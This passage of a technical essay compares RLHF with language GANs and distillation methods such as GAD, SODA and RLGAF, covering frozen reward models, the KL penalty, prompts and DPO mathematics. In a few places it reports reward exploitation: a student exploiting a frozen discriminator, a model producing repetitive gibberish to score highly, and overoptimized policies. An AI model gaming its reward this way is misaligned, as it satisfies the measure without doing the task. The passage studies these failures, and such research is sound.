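Alvarez-Melis and colleagues showed that a discriminator's advantage can in principle be turned into higher likelihood on the same training text. Human comparisons, by contrast, add information the text doesn't contain. In their sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues compared a model trained on human choices with one trained on a classifier of Amazon reviews, which had also learned from people but for a different purpose. People preferred the model trained on human choices for 77% of openings.

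It's harder to show that comparisons are better than more example summaries. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford a baseline where labellers spent the same number of hours writing good summaries, so some of the gain could come from the amount of human work rather than from the use of comparisons.

Recent methods also work without new human judgements. Wiliński and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations alone, and it improved both a base model and one that had already been supervised fine-tuned. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses a judge's estimate of whether an answer is a reference sample as the only reward, and reports that reasoning emerges without worked reasoning to imitate. Human judgements may still influence training indirectly when the examples come from a chat model, because its developers probably tuned it on human preferences.

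### A frozen reward and limited optimization

Freezing the reward model gives the language model a fixed target and prevents the reward model from losing its ability to detect earlier mistakes. But freezing did more harm than good in the most direct tests. Ziegler and colleagues' summariser did better with a retrained reward model, and a student model in the GAD paper soon learned to exploit a frozen discriminator.

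Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model much less often than a GAN typically updates its discriminator. They ran 2 million episodes in batches of 512, or about 3,900 batches, and used each reward model for about 200 batches on average. The reward model's target also stayed fixed, unlike a discriminator's. Slow updates combined with a fixed target may avoid both problems, but these experiments don't separate their effects.

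RLHF developers also stop early. Stiennon and colleagues' two final models had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting points, while a badly overoptimized one reached about 250. The best small language GANs also stayed close to their starting points because they used tiny learning rates, but they gained almost nothing. Limited optimization prevents damage in both cases, but it produces a large improvement only when the starting model can already produce better answers, which depends on pretraining.

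### The KL penalty

When Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model with a fixed sentiment classifier as the reward and no KL penalty, it wrote gibberish such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". An entropy bonus alone didn't prevent this, so the part of the KL penalty that favours text with high probability under the reference model must be what keeps the text readable.

A GAN needs the KL penalty less than RLHF does, because its discriminator can learn to reject gibberish at the next update. GAD used a KL weight of only 0.001, so a divergence of 100 reduces the reward by 0.1. Gao and colleagues' models also improved at first without any penalty. The penalty therefore explains how RLHF can work with a frozen reward better than it explains why language GANs failed.

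The KL penalty has limits within RLHF too. InstructGPT lost some ability in reading comprehension and translation. Raising the KL weight lowered the reward and never fully restored the two reading-comprehension scores that Ouyang and colleagues tracked. Mixing in likelihood updates on pretraining text worked better, much as real text had stabilised TextGAIL.

### Prompts

Many early language GANs generated sentences without a prompt, so a model could earn a high reward every time by repeating one sentence that the discriminator scored highly. With prompts, most fixed answers fail on most requests, although "I don't know" is an exception. Prompts also allow the reward to be based on comparisons between answers to the same request, so differences between topics don't affect it.

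TextGAIL supports this explanation, since it clearly beat likelihood training on two tasks with prompts but not on captions or news, which had no prompts. But *ColdGANs* reported gains on news without a prompt. Prompts also leave plenty of freedom, since about 57% of those in Ouyang and colleagues' reward-model data were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

### Discriminators on pretrained models

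Recent adversarial methods offer a natural test, because they keep the discriminator and change the starting point.

| | SeqGAN | InstructGPT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pairs mostly from the developer's own models | No | Yes | No |
| Reward aims at | Resemblance | Preference | Resemblance |
| New human judgements | No | Yes | No |
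| Reward frozen during reinforcement learning | No | Yes | No |
| KL penalty | No | Yes | Very weak |

GAD shares only the pretrained start and the prompts with InstructGPT, yet it improved its students. Damani and colleagues' discriminator, which rewards resemblance to human demonstrations alongside a check for correctness, also improved the models it trained. These results favour the stronger start as an explanation for RLHF's success and show that training can succeed with a moving, adversarial reward.

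GAD's results don't isolate the effect of pretraining, however, because GAD also replaced SeqGAN's loss with a pairwise one and standardised the rewards. With the older cross-entropy loss, the smallest Qwen student lost most of its advantage over likelihood training. A cleaner experiment would run GAD's algorithm on both a pretrained network and a small one trained only on the task.

The reverse experiment would keep the RLHF recipe and replace only the reward model with a discriminator. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed this, calling it Reinforcement Learning with Generative Adversarial Feedback (RLGAF). The discriminator learns to tell expert demonstrations from the model's answers, and the model trains on the discriminator's score using Ouyang and colleagues' PPO objective, including the KL penalty.

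The tests were small. With a simpler policy gradient, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 learned to give short answers like those in its training data, but they made less sense than the original model's and were sometimes repetitive. With PPO, eight of ten generated film reviews were positive. This is weak evidence of control because the real reviews shown to the discriminator were both positive and negative, so rewarding the model for matching them did not clearly favor positive reviews.

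Zhang and colleagues also reported that RLGAF beat RLHF on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with fewer training samples. They used only 30 test prompts, limited answers to 70 tokens and used an existing reward model for RLHF. The result makes the hybrid look plausible, but it is weak evidence about which reward is better at scale.

Some methods that are not called adversarial can still be seen as adversarial training. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) argues that self-play fine-tuning, in which a model learns to favour expert answers over its own, is a form of adversarial imitation with an implicit reward.

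### SODA and the fixed snapshot

SODA, published in April 2026 by Chen and colleagues, drops the discriminator. Like GAD, it aims to train a small student to imitate GPT-5-Chat. Before any training, the student answers every prompt once. SODA then briefly trains the student on the teacher's answers with likelihood training, followed by DPO with the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's original answer as rejected.

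DPO starts from the formula for the best model under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, so the language model can act as its own reward model. For a teacher's answer $y_T$ and the student's saved answer $y_S$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y_T)}{q_w(y_T)} - \beta\log\frac{q(y_S)}{q_w(y_S)}\right)$$

where $q$ is the student in training and $q_w$ is the student after its likelihood round. This is the loss of GAD's discriminator, with the student's own log-ratio in place of the discriminator's score.

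Across four students and four prompt sets, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 cases, with an average lead of 0.9 points. The lead was about 1.4 points for the Llama students and 0.4 for the Qwen students. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD, and SODA used 27% less memory. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from its original paper, so small differences in evaluation between the two groups could account for some of the lead.

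They also varied the rejected answers for two students. The table gives GPT-4o scores on the main test.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| GAD | 48.9 | 48.1 |
| SODA, student's original answers | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| SODA, answers from the other model family | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| SODA, deliberately poor GPT-4o-mini answers | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| SODA, fresh student answers from step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
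| SODA, fresh student answers from step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |

The student's own mistakes were the most useful negative examples, which supports one motive for adversarial training. But fresh mistakes worked less well than old ones. Chen and colleagues explain that the student's later answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, which weakens the contrast between them.

The mathematics of DPO suggests another reason. Let $\tau$ be the teacher's distribution and $q_0$ that of the rejected answers. By Ma and colleagues' result for the pairwise loss, the best score is $\log(\tau/q_0)$ plus a constant, so with unlimited data the student that minimises SODA's loss is

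$$q^* \propto q_w\left(\frac{\tau}{q_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If fresh answers already matched the teacher's, the ratio would be 1 and the best student would be $q_w$, the model before DPO. If Chen and colleagues left the reference model unchanged, fresh answers would pull the student back towards its likelihood-trained state. The scores for step 200 are indeed close to those of likelihood training. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against up-to-date feedback in general.

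By the same formula, SODA can overshoot the teacher. Suppose the teacher uses a list in 60% of answers, the original student in 40% and the student after likelihood training in 50%. The ideal SODA student then uses lists in 69% of answers at $\beta = 1$ and 84% at $\beta = 0.5$. SODA can end close to the teacher's distribution only if training stops soon enough, so it depends on limited optimization much as RLHF does.

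Chen and colleagues write that GAD suffers from severe training instability and include stability in a summary chart, but they report no failed GAD runs. GAD's developers, however, report stable training over thousands of steps. The truth may lie in between, since Ma and colleagues' GAD run finished without collapsing, but the student sometimes got ahead of the discriminator.

SODA is stronger evidence against the need for an adversary than against the need for pretraining. It used no discriminator, no new human judgements and no pairs of answers drawn from a single model, but its students were pretrained and answered prompts. It also depends on the teacher's answers being reliably better than the student's. Chen and colleagues expect that assumption to become unreliable for students of around 72 billion parameters or more, where some of the student's answers may be as good as the teacher's.
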